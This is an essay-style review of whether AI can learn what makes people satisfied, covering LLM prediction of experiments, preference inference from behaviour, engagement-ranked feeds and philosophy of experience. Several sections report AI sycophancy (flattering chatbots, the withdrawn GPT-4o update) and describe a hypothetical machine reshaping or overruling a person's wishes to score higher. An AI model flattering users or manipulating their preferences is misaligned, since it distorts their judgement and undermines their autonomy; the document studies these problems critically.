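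In the final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues report that GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the actual results of experiments that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended. So the model wasn't simply recalling the answers. The correlations were lower for a separate collection of 15 "megastudies", which each tested many treatments at once, but they were about as high as those for experts' pooled predictions.

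The predicted effects were also too big, at around twice their real size according to the economist Steve Bickley. A correlation doesn't reveal this kind of mistake. If three messages really shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. A campaign choosing between leaflets may only need to rank them, but an AI deciding whether some satisfaction outweighs its downsides has to know how large that satisfaction is.

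It seems harder to predict whom something affects than whether it works on average. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and colleagues that reran 154 psychology experiments on GPT-4 instead of people. The model reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. An example of an interaction would be a promotion hurting anxious people more than calm ones.

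### Centaur and its critics

Another approach is to train a model directly on what people did in experiments. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote the choices out as text and used them to adapt Meta's Llama language model into a model they called Centaur.

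Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on data that differed from its training data to varying degrees. The easiest test used new people in experiments already in its training data. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 per cent for psychologists' specialised models and 56 per cent for Llama before the extra training. These percentages are converted from the logarithmic scores that Binz and colleagues report.

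The other tests changed the experiment. Centaur's training data included a game about spaceships searching for treasure. When the researchers replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, Centaur gave people's real answers a typical probability of 60 per cent, compared with 54 for the specialised model. It also did better than its rivals on a gambling game with three options, after training on games with two options and games with more than three, which is almost literally interpolation. The task least like the training data was logical reasoning, which the researchers had left out of it entirely. Centaur's figure there was only 19 per cent, compared with 15 for Llama. These figures are only roughly comparable across tasks, because the tasks don't all offer the same number of answers.

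In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Liu and Ding suspected that Centaur was exploiting patterns in the sequence of answers. They took four tasks on which it had done especially well and deleted the instructions, leaving only a transcript of the session. Centaur still outperformed the psychologists' models on all four. When they deleted everything except the letters of the options people had chosen, it outperformed those models on two. They also replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time, but Centaur did not follow it.

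The test with the false instruction to always choose J counts less against Centaur than it seems to, because the transcript that followed showed a person who was plainly not doing so, and a good predictor of that person should ignore the instruction too. The other two tests show that a good part of Centaur's score can come from people's habits of repeating or alternating their choices. Centaur did best with the full original text, so it was using the rest as well. But an AI can't rely on such habits to predict how people will feel about something new, because there are no earlier answers to continue from.

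Other critics object to Centaur as a model of the human mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people make choices. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that it lacks basic human limits and behaves wildly when given absurd instructions. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very unlike ours. These problems don't make Centaur's predictions worse where data are plentiful, but they make its predictions hard to trust elsewhere, because what fails in a new situation may be the part that nobody modelled.

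### Can models predict how satisfied people are?

Predicting people's choices in a game is different from predicting how satisfied they are with their lives. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested four language models on life satisfaction, using World Values Survey answers from 64,000 people in 64 countries. Each model was given a person's income, health, country and other details, and guessed their life satisfaction out of 10. The guesses were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, depending on the model. An ordinary regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each detail, was off by 1.37 on average.

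All the models were least accurate about the least satisfied people, whom an AI meant to reduce suffering would most need to understand. They also underestimated the differences between countries. After allowing for individual circumstances, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of that level. The models gave too much weight to education, and too little to income and people's sense of freedom.

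In a further experiment, the researchers gave the models made-up findings, such as that hearing unicorn voices makes people more satisfied with life and having a dinosaur companion makes them less satisfied. They then asked about situations whose wording fell between those in the findings. Three of the four models gave in-between answers. The models were interpolating between phrases, but situations with similar descriptions may not feel similar.

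These were small, cheap models even in 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The comparison also favored the regression, because the researchers fitted it to answers from the same survey, which gave it direct evidence of how satisfaction varied with people's circumstances. But the result still shows that a modest amount of relevant data helped prediction more than an enormous amount of general text. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues found something similar in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Training models on individual answers from 210 past experiments made them better at predicting the results of studies that were not in the training data.

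The newest results are more impressive. Vivalt gave several recent models the published plans of economic trials and asked them to predict effects that became public only after the models' training data ended. Her main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers. Only the 862 that became public from May 2026 onwards were recent enough to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Half of its predictions were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result.

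She compared methods by their average squared error, which gives large misses more weight. Astra scored 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. GPT-5.1, the oldest model in the test, scored 0.030 on the same questions, and the other models all scored close to Astra. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly good, with wider ranges for the effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

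Part of each prediction error comes from noise in the trial's own result, which is greater when the trial has few participants. Removing this noise where the data allow it lowers Astra's score to 0.0145, or a typical error of about 0.12 SD. That is accurate enough to identify a programme that has a large effect on people's lives, but not to tell whether leaving Facebook makes people feel better or worse.

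The trial plans helped as well. Economists had already chosen treatments that they thought worth testing, and some plans may have included pilot results. Few of the treatments did any harm, so a model could get the direction right most of the time by predicting a benefit. The models' training data also included the results of many earlier experiments. Their success is evidence that old experiments help to predict similar new ones, but it is far from showing that the old experiments were unnecessary.

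### Lives that nobody has led

Suppose that nobody in the records got more than 70 per cent of what they wanted, and that up to that point people who got more were a little happier. On one theory, happiness keeps rising up to 100 per cent, while on another, people who get more than 80 per cent run out of things to look forward to and fall into the boredom that Schopenhauer described. Both theories fit every record. A superintelligence that granted wishes would move people into the range where the theories differ. The claim that satisfied desires lead to suffering would matter most in that range, but it is also hardest to check there because the records don't cover it.

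The records have other gaps of this kind. Nobody has lived for three hundred years, or taken a drug that permanently removes craving but leaves every other motive intact. No country has made all its citizens rich overnight. The cash trials gave money to a few people whose neighbours mostly got none. If contentment depends partly on comparison with neighbours, as Rayo and Becker's theory implies, giving everyone money could affect contentment quite differently.

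Predictions about new conditions are not hopeless. Engineers design bridges longer than any that exist, because they know how steel behaves and have tested samples of it under greater loads than the bridge will carry. An AI that understood in similar detail how the brain produces contentment might predict a life nobody has led. Existing records don't yet contain that understanding, and getting it would take experiments of its own. (Simulating people is another possibility, with problems of its own.)

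More ordinary questions, such as whether people who crave less suffer less, also need new trials. Nobody can now measure how much people craved when they took part in a meditation trial ten years ago.

Some of these trials would be easy to run and others indefensible. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges drew up in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, makes voluntary consent essential and requires that subjects be free to stop if they feel unable to go on. Researchers who study unemployment therefore have to wait for natural experiments such as factory closures. Consent is also weaker when nobody can describe what the volunteer is agreeing to. A woman who joins a cash trial has some idea what an extra thousand dollars a month would be like, but very little idea what it would be like to stop craving anything.

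Trials also take time, and an AI can't shorten them by thinking faster. To learn how a treatment affects a marriage after fifty years, it would have to wait fifty years. It could look for early signs instead, but those can mislead. In the American cash trial, the early drop in stress did not last, so a one-year trial would have given a much more favorable result.

Stopping a trial does not always undo its effects. A child raised in an experimental way cannot have another childhood, and an operation on the brain's reward system may be permanent. It makes sense to start with a few informed volunteers and short, reversible changes, such as living without a phone. These trials would miss effects that appear only when a change is permanent or when everybody makes it at once.

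Small effects also take many people to detect. By a common rule of thumb, a trial with two equal groups needs about 16 / d² people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations (SD). Detecting an effect of 0.35 SD, like that of the German payments on life satisfaction, therefore takes about 130 people per group, while detecting one of 0.06 SD, like that of leaving Facebook, takes about 4,400.

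Language models could reduce the number of participants these trials need. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) argues that simulated participants are too unreliable to replace real ones, and studies ways of using model predictions alongside them. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) develops one such method. A model predicts each participant's outcome from what researchers knew about them beforehand, and the researchers then compare how far the real outcomes differ from the predictions in each group. Because participants are assigned to groups at random, bad predictions don't bias the result, while good ones remove some of the noise. If the predictions account for a quarter of the variation between people, the trial needs about a quarter fewer participants, or 3,300 per group instead of 4,400.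 The reduction would probably be smallest for the most unfamiliar new ways of living, because the models have the least relevant data about them.

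## Do choices and ratings show what is good for people?

An AI can learn a lot about what people will do by studying their past choices. To learn what is good for them, it also has to know which of those choices were mistakes, and a record of the choices doesn't show that.

### One habit, three explanations

Suppose a woman eats a slice of cake every day. She may love cake and be acting sensibly. She may dislike it but always choose what she values least. Or she may not care about cake and eat it only out of habit. The table gives invented values for each case.

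| | Value of eating cake | Value of not eating it | How she decides | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher value | Eats cake |
| Perverse cake-hater | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower value | Eats cake |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Eats cake whatever the values are | Eats cake |

These rows correspond to three constructions in a proof from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The proof divides a person into a "reward function", which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes both her good sense and her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. For any behaviour and any set of values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values, even if only by ignoring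 them. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any values.

Watching her for longer doesn't help. Suppose someone offers her five pounds to skip the cake and she refuses. Her refusal fits both a sensible woman who values the cake at more than five pounds and a perverse one who hates the cake, would like the money, and chooses against her own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so the observer has nothing left to learn from her behaviour.

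Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help either to favour the explanation with the shortest computer program, as Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner would. A computer can work out the woman's behaviour from any explanation that fits it, by running her planner on her values, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Yet the explanation in each row of the table is only slightly longer than that program. For the sensible cake-lover, a programmer adds an instruction that gives a value of 1 to whatever the woman does and 0 to everything else, and another that picks the highest value. For the perverse one, he also adds two minus signs. For the creature of habit, he sets every value to zero and has the planner reproduce the behaviour.

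A believable explanation would be longer. For example, she might like cake quite a lot, eat more of it than she wants to because her office is above a bakery, and resist better on days when she has slept. To write this explanation as a program, a programmer has to specify which slices were mistakes and how bad each one was. If an AI halves the starting probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program, an explanation starts out about a billion times less likely than one that is 30 bits shorter.

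Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. They point out that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and people, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions, so we can hardly determine the right judgement from behaviour alone. They also mention an experiment in which people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things. It is easy to call this irrational, but a full explanation would have to include how irrational it was and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument about length also has a loophole, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the believable explanation is the shortest, but they would already have to know that explanation.

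The trick with the minus signs works on the believable explanation too. If we reverse all the woman's values and the way she acts on them, the result fits her behaviour equally well and is hardly any longer. So an AI can't use a preference for simplicity to decide whether to give people what they seem to want or the opposite. If the AI assumes nothing about how rational people are, then whatever it does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some set of values that fits all its data.

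The old claim that satisfying desires leads to suffering implies that people regularly pursue what hurts them. Someone who believes this claim and someone who doesn't could watch the same woman all her life and agree on every slice of cake she chose to eat, but still disagree about whether eating it was good for her.

### What would break the tie?

The usual solution in AI research is to assume that people are roughly rational but make random slips. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the standard formula for this, in which the probability of a choice rises with its value:

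P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

The number β measures how rational the person is. At zero she chooses at random, and as β increases she picks the best option more reliably. If she eats cake on 19 days out of 20, the odds are 19 to 1, so β times the difference in value between cake and no cake must equal the natural logarithm of 19, or about 2.9. If β is 1, cake is worth 2.9 units more to her than no cake, but if β is −1, it is worth 2.9 units less. The researchers' conclusion that she likes cake therefore depends on their assumption that β is positive.

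That seems safe to assume, but it isn't safe to assume that slips are random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people deviate from their best choice in systematic ways, for instance by fearing losses more than they value equal gains. Under the formula, a smoker's daily habit would therefore count as an intense preference.

Examining how a person reaches a choice might help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which loses to Bob only if he has the right pair of tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice decides to call rather than fold. She may want to win money and be judging by the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging by his confidence that he will. The values in these two explanations are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell from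 her code which was right, because one version would estimate her chances from the cards and call when they were good, while the other would estimate them from Bob's behaviour and call when they were poor.

This works only if the part of the code labelled "chance of winning" actually represents that chance. A human brain has no labels, so somebody has to work out what its activity represents, typically by comparing it with what the person says and does.

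Asking the cake-eater how she feels, or looking at her face, only gives the AI more behaviour to interpret, and a thoroughly perverse person might say the opposite of what she feels. To use her answer, the AI has to assume that people mostly tell the truth about their feelings. Evolution doesn't justify assuming that behaviour matches feelings either, since natural selection works on what animals do, and an animal that hated food but reliably ate it would still have survived.

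Some of these assumptions are partly empirical. Researchers can test whether smiling goes with enjoyment by asking smiling people how they feel, and they can test whether the answers are honest by offering money or checking brain activity. But each test relies on some other assumption about how feelings show themselves, and no outside observer can test all of these assumptions at once. Other assumptions are not empirical at all. For example, no observation could show that the woman's calm opinion of her cake habit should count for more than her appetite at four o'clock.

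Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison fits the question of whose judgement should count better than it fits questions about feelings. Whether the cake gives the woman pleasure is a fact about her, which she presumably knows, even if her behaviour can't reveal it. The result limits what an AI can learn from behaviour, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to learn about feelings.

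People judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation, and they hope that a few such assumptions would let an AI learn the rest from data. This seems reasonable, and people building an AI don't need to worry much about someone who hates cake but perversely eats it. Milder cases are more of a problem, because the same person may eat for pleasure one day and against her better judgement the next.

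### Two selves sharing one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she was hoping he would take it away. Online platforms are in the host's position, since they see what people consume but rarely see whether people are glad of it afterwards.

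In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user looking at a series of posts or videos has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform. Each item she is interested in is worth v to her on average, but looking at it means giving up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she is still interested with probability q. But each item has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, who then goes straight on to the next one whether or not the reflective self has had enough. They call p "moreishness".

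On average the user wants to see 1/(1 − q) items, and then sits through another p/(1 − p) that do nothing for her except use up her time. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The numbers below are invented to fit the model, with v equal to 2 and W equal to 1.

| | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original content | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
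| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Content that is harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |

If a platform changed its content and the average session doubled from 10 items to 20, it could not tell from this whether it had doubled the benefit to its users or eliminated it. If it made the content any more moreish than in the last row, the reflective self would expect to lose by visiting and would stop coming, so session length would drop from 20 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

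They also show that moreishness is not always bad, because content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. If each item's value rises from 2 towards 2.4 as p goes from 0 towards 1, the net benefit rises to a peak of 11 when p is 0.5, then falls back to zero when p is about 0.93. Sessions keep getting longer throughout. So a platform that pursues longer sessions might benefit its users for some time, then begin to harm them without any change in the trend it was watching.

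The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy, with no greedy motives, but it misunderstands what their behaviour means. A well-meaning AI that studies people's choices is in roughly the same situation. In this model, whether users come back is a better signal, because the reflective self controls that decision. Returning after a week away is therefore better evidence of what makes a user happy than staying on the platform until two in the morning.

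In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume rather than show that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Few people would object to this for potato chips. But reflective selves can also be anxious, snobbish or too hard on themselves. A man who, on reflection, disapproves of every evening he spends watching football may be wrong about what is good for him.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

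In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking system against its users' own opinions (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Twitter (now X) chose tweets for each user by predicting which ones they would reply to, share or linger over. The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the system would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked users about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

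The users slightly preferred the tweets Twitter had picked, by 0.06 SD. But among political tweets they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18 SD. The tweets Twitter picked were angrier, by 0.47 SD, and more hostile to the other political side. They made readers angrier and also a little happier.

Milli and colleagues conclude that Twitter's ranking does not cater to what users say they want. The evidence supports this for political tweets, but across all tweets, users very slightly preferred the ranked set. Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so the system looked much better judged by people's behaviour than by their answers.

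A later audit compared the feed with people's values instead of their opinions of single posts. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about values such as tradition, security and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the same values in posts. The accounts people followed expressed values similar to their own (average correlation 0.30). But among those accounts' posts, the ranking favoured ones whose values were, if anything, opposed to the user's (correlation −0.15). In a second study, the feed was still misaligned for Democrats but slightly aligned for Republicans.

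Replies may explain part of this. Posts that people liked or shared tended to match their values, while posts that Democrats replied to tended slightly the other way, presumably because they were arguing. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded responses, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a stranger may therefore receive more posts by people like that stranger. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test, and their data on personal responses came from only 149 people.

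The finding about replies is still useful for inferring preferences from behaviour. "Engagement" includes actions that mean very different things, and a system that could tell an angry reply from a grateful one would make fewer mistakes.

### Flattery and high ratings

People's ratings can be a poor guide to what is good for them, even though asking people directly seems a natural improvement on watching what they click. Companies that make chatbots routinely invite users to give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users talked to, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on these ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some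 expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but users in small-scale tests seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

AI researchers call this kind of excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence of its effects on people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted that the writer of each post had behaved badly. In 51 per cent of cases, on average, the models responded that the writer was not at fault.

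The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel of their own and discuss it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half got a chatbot made to be sycophantic, and half got one less ready to take their side. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again. An experiment with 804 people who read about imaginary quarrels gave similar results. The version published in *Science*, by Cheng and colleagues (2026), adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people, and reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

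Nobody followed up with the participants to find out whether they apologised, or whether they were happier if they didn't. Some of them may have been in the right, since the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous quarrels. There was also no group that talked to no chatbot, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between the groups came from the flattering chatbot making people more stubborn and how much came from the other one making them more conciliatory.

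These gaps matter less for the question of ratings. Each person was randomly assigned a chatbot, so the flattery itself must have raised the scores. A company that trained its chatbot on such scores would teach it to flatter, whether or not flattery is good for its users. The scores would also mislead a researcher who used them to measure the quality of advice.

Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might be distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a man's suspicion that his family is plotting against him. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users rated conversations with more potential for harm higher than usual. Ratings were lower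 than usual when there were signs that users had acted on a distorted judgement and regretted it. Users who had come to believe something false still rated their conversations highly.

These were a model's readings of transcripts, so they are weak evidence about how anyone's life went. But the difference between the two groups makes sense, because a rating can reflect only the mistakes that the rater has noticed. A woman who sends her sister an angry message written by a chatbot may soon find out that it was a mistake, while a man who has become convinced of a plot has no similar moment of finding out.

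People may be drawn to an AI companion without gaining from it. In one trial, by researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, nearly a thousand people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier at the end and more dependent on it, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have used it more. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. Some people became attached to it, but a month of conversations brought no clear benefit to their mental health or social lives.

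Attachment without benefit resembles the separation of wanting from liking in Berridge's experiments, but a person may still enjoy a chat that leaves his health unchanged, just as he may enjoy a film. To show that wanting had separated from liking, a trial would have to ask people repeatedly how much they enjoyed the conversations and how strongly they felt drawn to the next one, and find that the enjoyment faded while the pull did not. Cheng and colleagues asked whether people would use the chatbot again, which does not distinguish wanting from liking.

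### Systems that change what people want

An AI that talks to the woman every day may change her feelings about cake, which so far have stayed the same while an observer tried to work them out. If the AI gets credit for satisfying her preferences, it can earn that credit either by helping her get what she wants or by leading her to want something easier to provide.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how a machine could end up doing this while appearing to respect her wishes. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it can either leave her as she is and satisfy her present wishes to the value of 10, or turn her into someone who wants only to watch a blinking light and then give her the light. The machine assigns a 95 per cent probability to her original wishes being the ones that count, and by those wishes her new life is worth 8. It assigns the other 5 per cent to the new wish, by which her life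 is worth 100 because the wish is so easy to satisfy. The expected value of changing her is 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 100 = 12.6, which is more than the 10 from leaving her as she is.

The problem remains even if the machine knows exactly what she values. If she is not perfectly rational, the machine can serve those values better by taking over her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their mathematics contains nothing corresponding to mental integrity or self-determination, so it gives no reason to prefer helping her to overruling her.

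*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that training methods which treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for influencing people in ways they would not want. The paper also compares eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change. Each one either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be of much use.

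Neither the old preferences nor the new ones can serve as a safeguard in every case. If only the old ones count, a teacher who gets a bored teenager to love chemistry has not benefited him. Counting only the new ones would mean that the woman with the blinking light has no grounds for complaint.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that people have an untouched set of preferences to protect. They review research suggesting that people have preferences on several levels, from passing urges to lifelong values, and form many of them only as they act, use tools and deal with other people. Measuring a preference can also change it. People like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent, and they may rank options differently when asked to price them than when asked to choose. On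 this view, an AI that asks a man whether he is satisfied with his marriage may help form the opinion it records.

Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to govern how preferences change over time. They propose that the changes should be coherent, rest on true beliefs, involve no manipulation, and win the person's approval on reflection, among other conditions. The reflection condition looks weak on its own, because a person whose preferences a machine has successfully reshaped will approve of the result. The conditions about true beliefs and manipulation protect people more, and an outsider can at least partly check them by finding out what the system told people and whether it was accurate.

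They also point out that people often want their preferences changed. Parents teach children to be fair, doctors help patients to stop wanting cigarettes, and Buddhists practice to change how they desire. If an AI reduced people's craving and their reports of suffering fell, the reports alone would not show whether the AI had done the best thing it could for them or had taught them to stop complaining.

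### Ratings, norms and aspirations

One proposed remedy is to keep using people's judgements but collect better ones. Milli and colleagues tested this by taking the twenty or so tweets that each user had rated and making a hypothetical set of the ten the user most wanted to see. This set contained less anger than Twitter's and made readers happier. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers then added a rule of their own, which did not come from the users' ratings. When a user wanted to see two tweets equally, they chose the less hostile one. This sharply reduced hostility without losing tweets from the other side.

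In a field test described by Northwestern University (2026), researchers also changed the feed itself, giving less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic. They surveyed users every week for two months. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. This suggests that much of what holds people's attention could be removed without reducing their enjoyment.

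Delayed ratings would catch some of the errors that immediate ones miss. Someone who has slept on a quarrel may think less of the chatbot that encouraged it. But delay only helps if people discover the mistake, and later ratings depend on memory. In Kahneman's cold-water experiment, most people chose to repeat the longer trial, which had a less painful ending. An AI that optimised next-day ratings might learn to give every unpleasant experience a gentle ending. Comparing ratings at the time, later ratings, and whether people come back would reduce the effect of flaws in any one measure, but someone would still have to decide what to do when the measures disagreed.

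Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to give up preferences as the target. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, and that a single score cannot represent someone who regards her career and her children as incomparable. In their view, an AI should instead meet the standards that suit its role, as a good doctor or librarian does, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards. An assistant built this way would not need to decide whether cake is good for the woman. It might answer her questions honestly, mention the diabetes in her family if that seemed relevant, and respect her decision.

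This approach suits ordinary assistance and avoids the worst results of assuming that people want whatever they click on. But it still requires knowing what is good for people. Medical ethics requires doctors to obtain consent and do no harm, but somebody had to discover that bloodletting was harmful. Similarly, people who negotiate the standards for an AI companion will want to know whether companions make users lonelier. If most of these negotiators have false beliefs about what satisfies people, their standards may contain the same mistakes.

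Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, raise a related objection to negotiated standards: people with bad values may agree on bad standards. They would rather aim for what people hope AI will be like than for what people reward in the moment. Users say they want honesty and accuracy, but rate flattery more highly. Kazeev and Phan would therefore train AI systems to be competent, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and respect for law, and would judge advice by its results. They would judge advice about a quarrel, for example, by whether the relationship recovered, not by whether the user liked the answer.

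An AI that learned from results would discover that some lies are good for people. If patients who overestimate their chances take their pills more reliably, a system that counts only recoveries will learn to exaggerate their chances. Kazeev and Phan accept that this follows from judging by outcomes, so they make honesty a limit on what the AI may do rather than one benefit to weigh against others. Their scheme protects against both flattery and well-meant deception. It helps less with welfare, because the user's goal still determines which results count. If the cake-eater wants to enjoy herself but is wrong about what she enjoys, an honest assistant could tell her how she rated each of the last hundred slices. But if she would drop her goal after reaching it, competent help will only make her reach it sooner.

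They also discuss asking people "what would you prefer if this belief turned out to be false?" This is close to the extrapolation that CEV proposes, but done one belief at a time. They consider it a partial improvement on ordinary feedback, since people's existing beliefs can still distort their answers. For example, a man who is certain that a bigger house will make him happy can say what he would want if it wouldn't, but his answer is a guess about himself, made while he still believes that the house will make him happy.

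## Must the AI have the experience, or simulate it, to know about it?

A man who is certain that a bigger house will make him happy is guessing, because he has not yet lived in one. An AI advising him would have far less experience to draw on, since it has never lived in any house and may never have felt pleased or disappointed about anything. If someone has to have felt something to know about it, no amount of data would make up for that lack of experience.

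### Bats, Martians and Mary

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, made the best-known case that observing a creature from outside misses something about its experience. Most bats find their way by sonar. They shriek, and their brains work out the distance, size and movement of objects from the echoes. A zoologist could describe all this without having any idea how it feels to the bat. A person who imagines having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth at dusk and spending the day upside down in an attic learns only what it would be like for him to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

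Nagel thinks we can grasp someone else's experience only to the extent that we are similar enough to take up their point of view. People can reasonably conclude that bats feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger, but they can't conceive of exactly how these feel to a bat. He sees the same difficulty between a person who can see and hear and one who was born deaf and blind. He also imagines intelligent Martians studying us. They might learn more about the human brain than we ever will and still be unable to conceive of what it is like to be human. They would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing more to know, because humans know what it is like.

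An AI studying human satisfaction could be in the Martians' position even if it had feelings, because its feelings might be nothing like ours. But in a later reply to a critic, Nagel denied ever having held that we can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat. He welcomed research on bats' experiences as the kind of "objective phenomenology" he had proposed, a way of describing experiences, at least in part, to beings who can't have them. Such a description of boredom might cover how it builds up, whether it comes in waves, and what relieves it.

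The philosopher Frank Jackson drew a bolder conclusion from a thought experiment he published in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from black-and-white books and television. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something when she leaves the room and first sees red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical. Philosophers call this the knowledge argument.

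David Lewis replied in 1988 that Mary gains abilities, not information. On his view, she can now imagine red, remember it, and recognise it by sight, but her books had left out no facts. The usual objection is that people can know what an experience is like without having these abilities. Someone looking at a wall painted an unusual shade of red knows how that shade looks, but may be unable to picture it a minute later or pick it out from similar shades.

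Jackson originally held that the non-physical qualities of experience have no effect on the physical world. But if that were true, Mary would have gasped at the sight of red, and Jackson would have written the same article about these qualities, even if they didn't exist. By 2003 he had changed his mind and decided that Mary learns no new fact. He now thought that seeing red puts her in a state that represents the world to her in a new way, and that her strong impression of having discovered a further fact is an illusion.

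An AI's designers don't have to settle this dispute. Jackson's Mary knows every physical fact, so with enough computing power she could predict, before leaving her room, everything people would ever say or do about red. Whatever she lacks would not improve those predictions. An AI with equally complete physical knowledge of desire could predict who, after a promotion, would complain, start looking for another job, or take up meditation.

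No real AI will know that much, and when knowledge is incomplete, having had an experience is very useful. A woman who once found an easy job boring can guess that her colleague will too, without studying his brain, because she uses her own mind as a model of his. The abilities Lewis describes are therefore useful in practice, which the debate about Mary tends to obscure. An AI without them needs a substitute, such as the statistical regularities that let language models predict people's responses, or a detailed simulation of the colleague.

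### Valuing a life one has not tried

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences, even the person who will have them cannot judge their value in advance. She imagines being invited to become a vampire. Her friends have all done it and say it is wonderful, but also that no human could understand what it is like.

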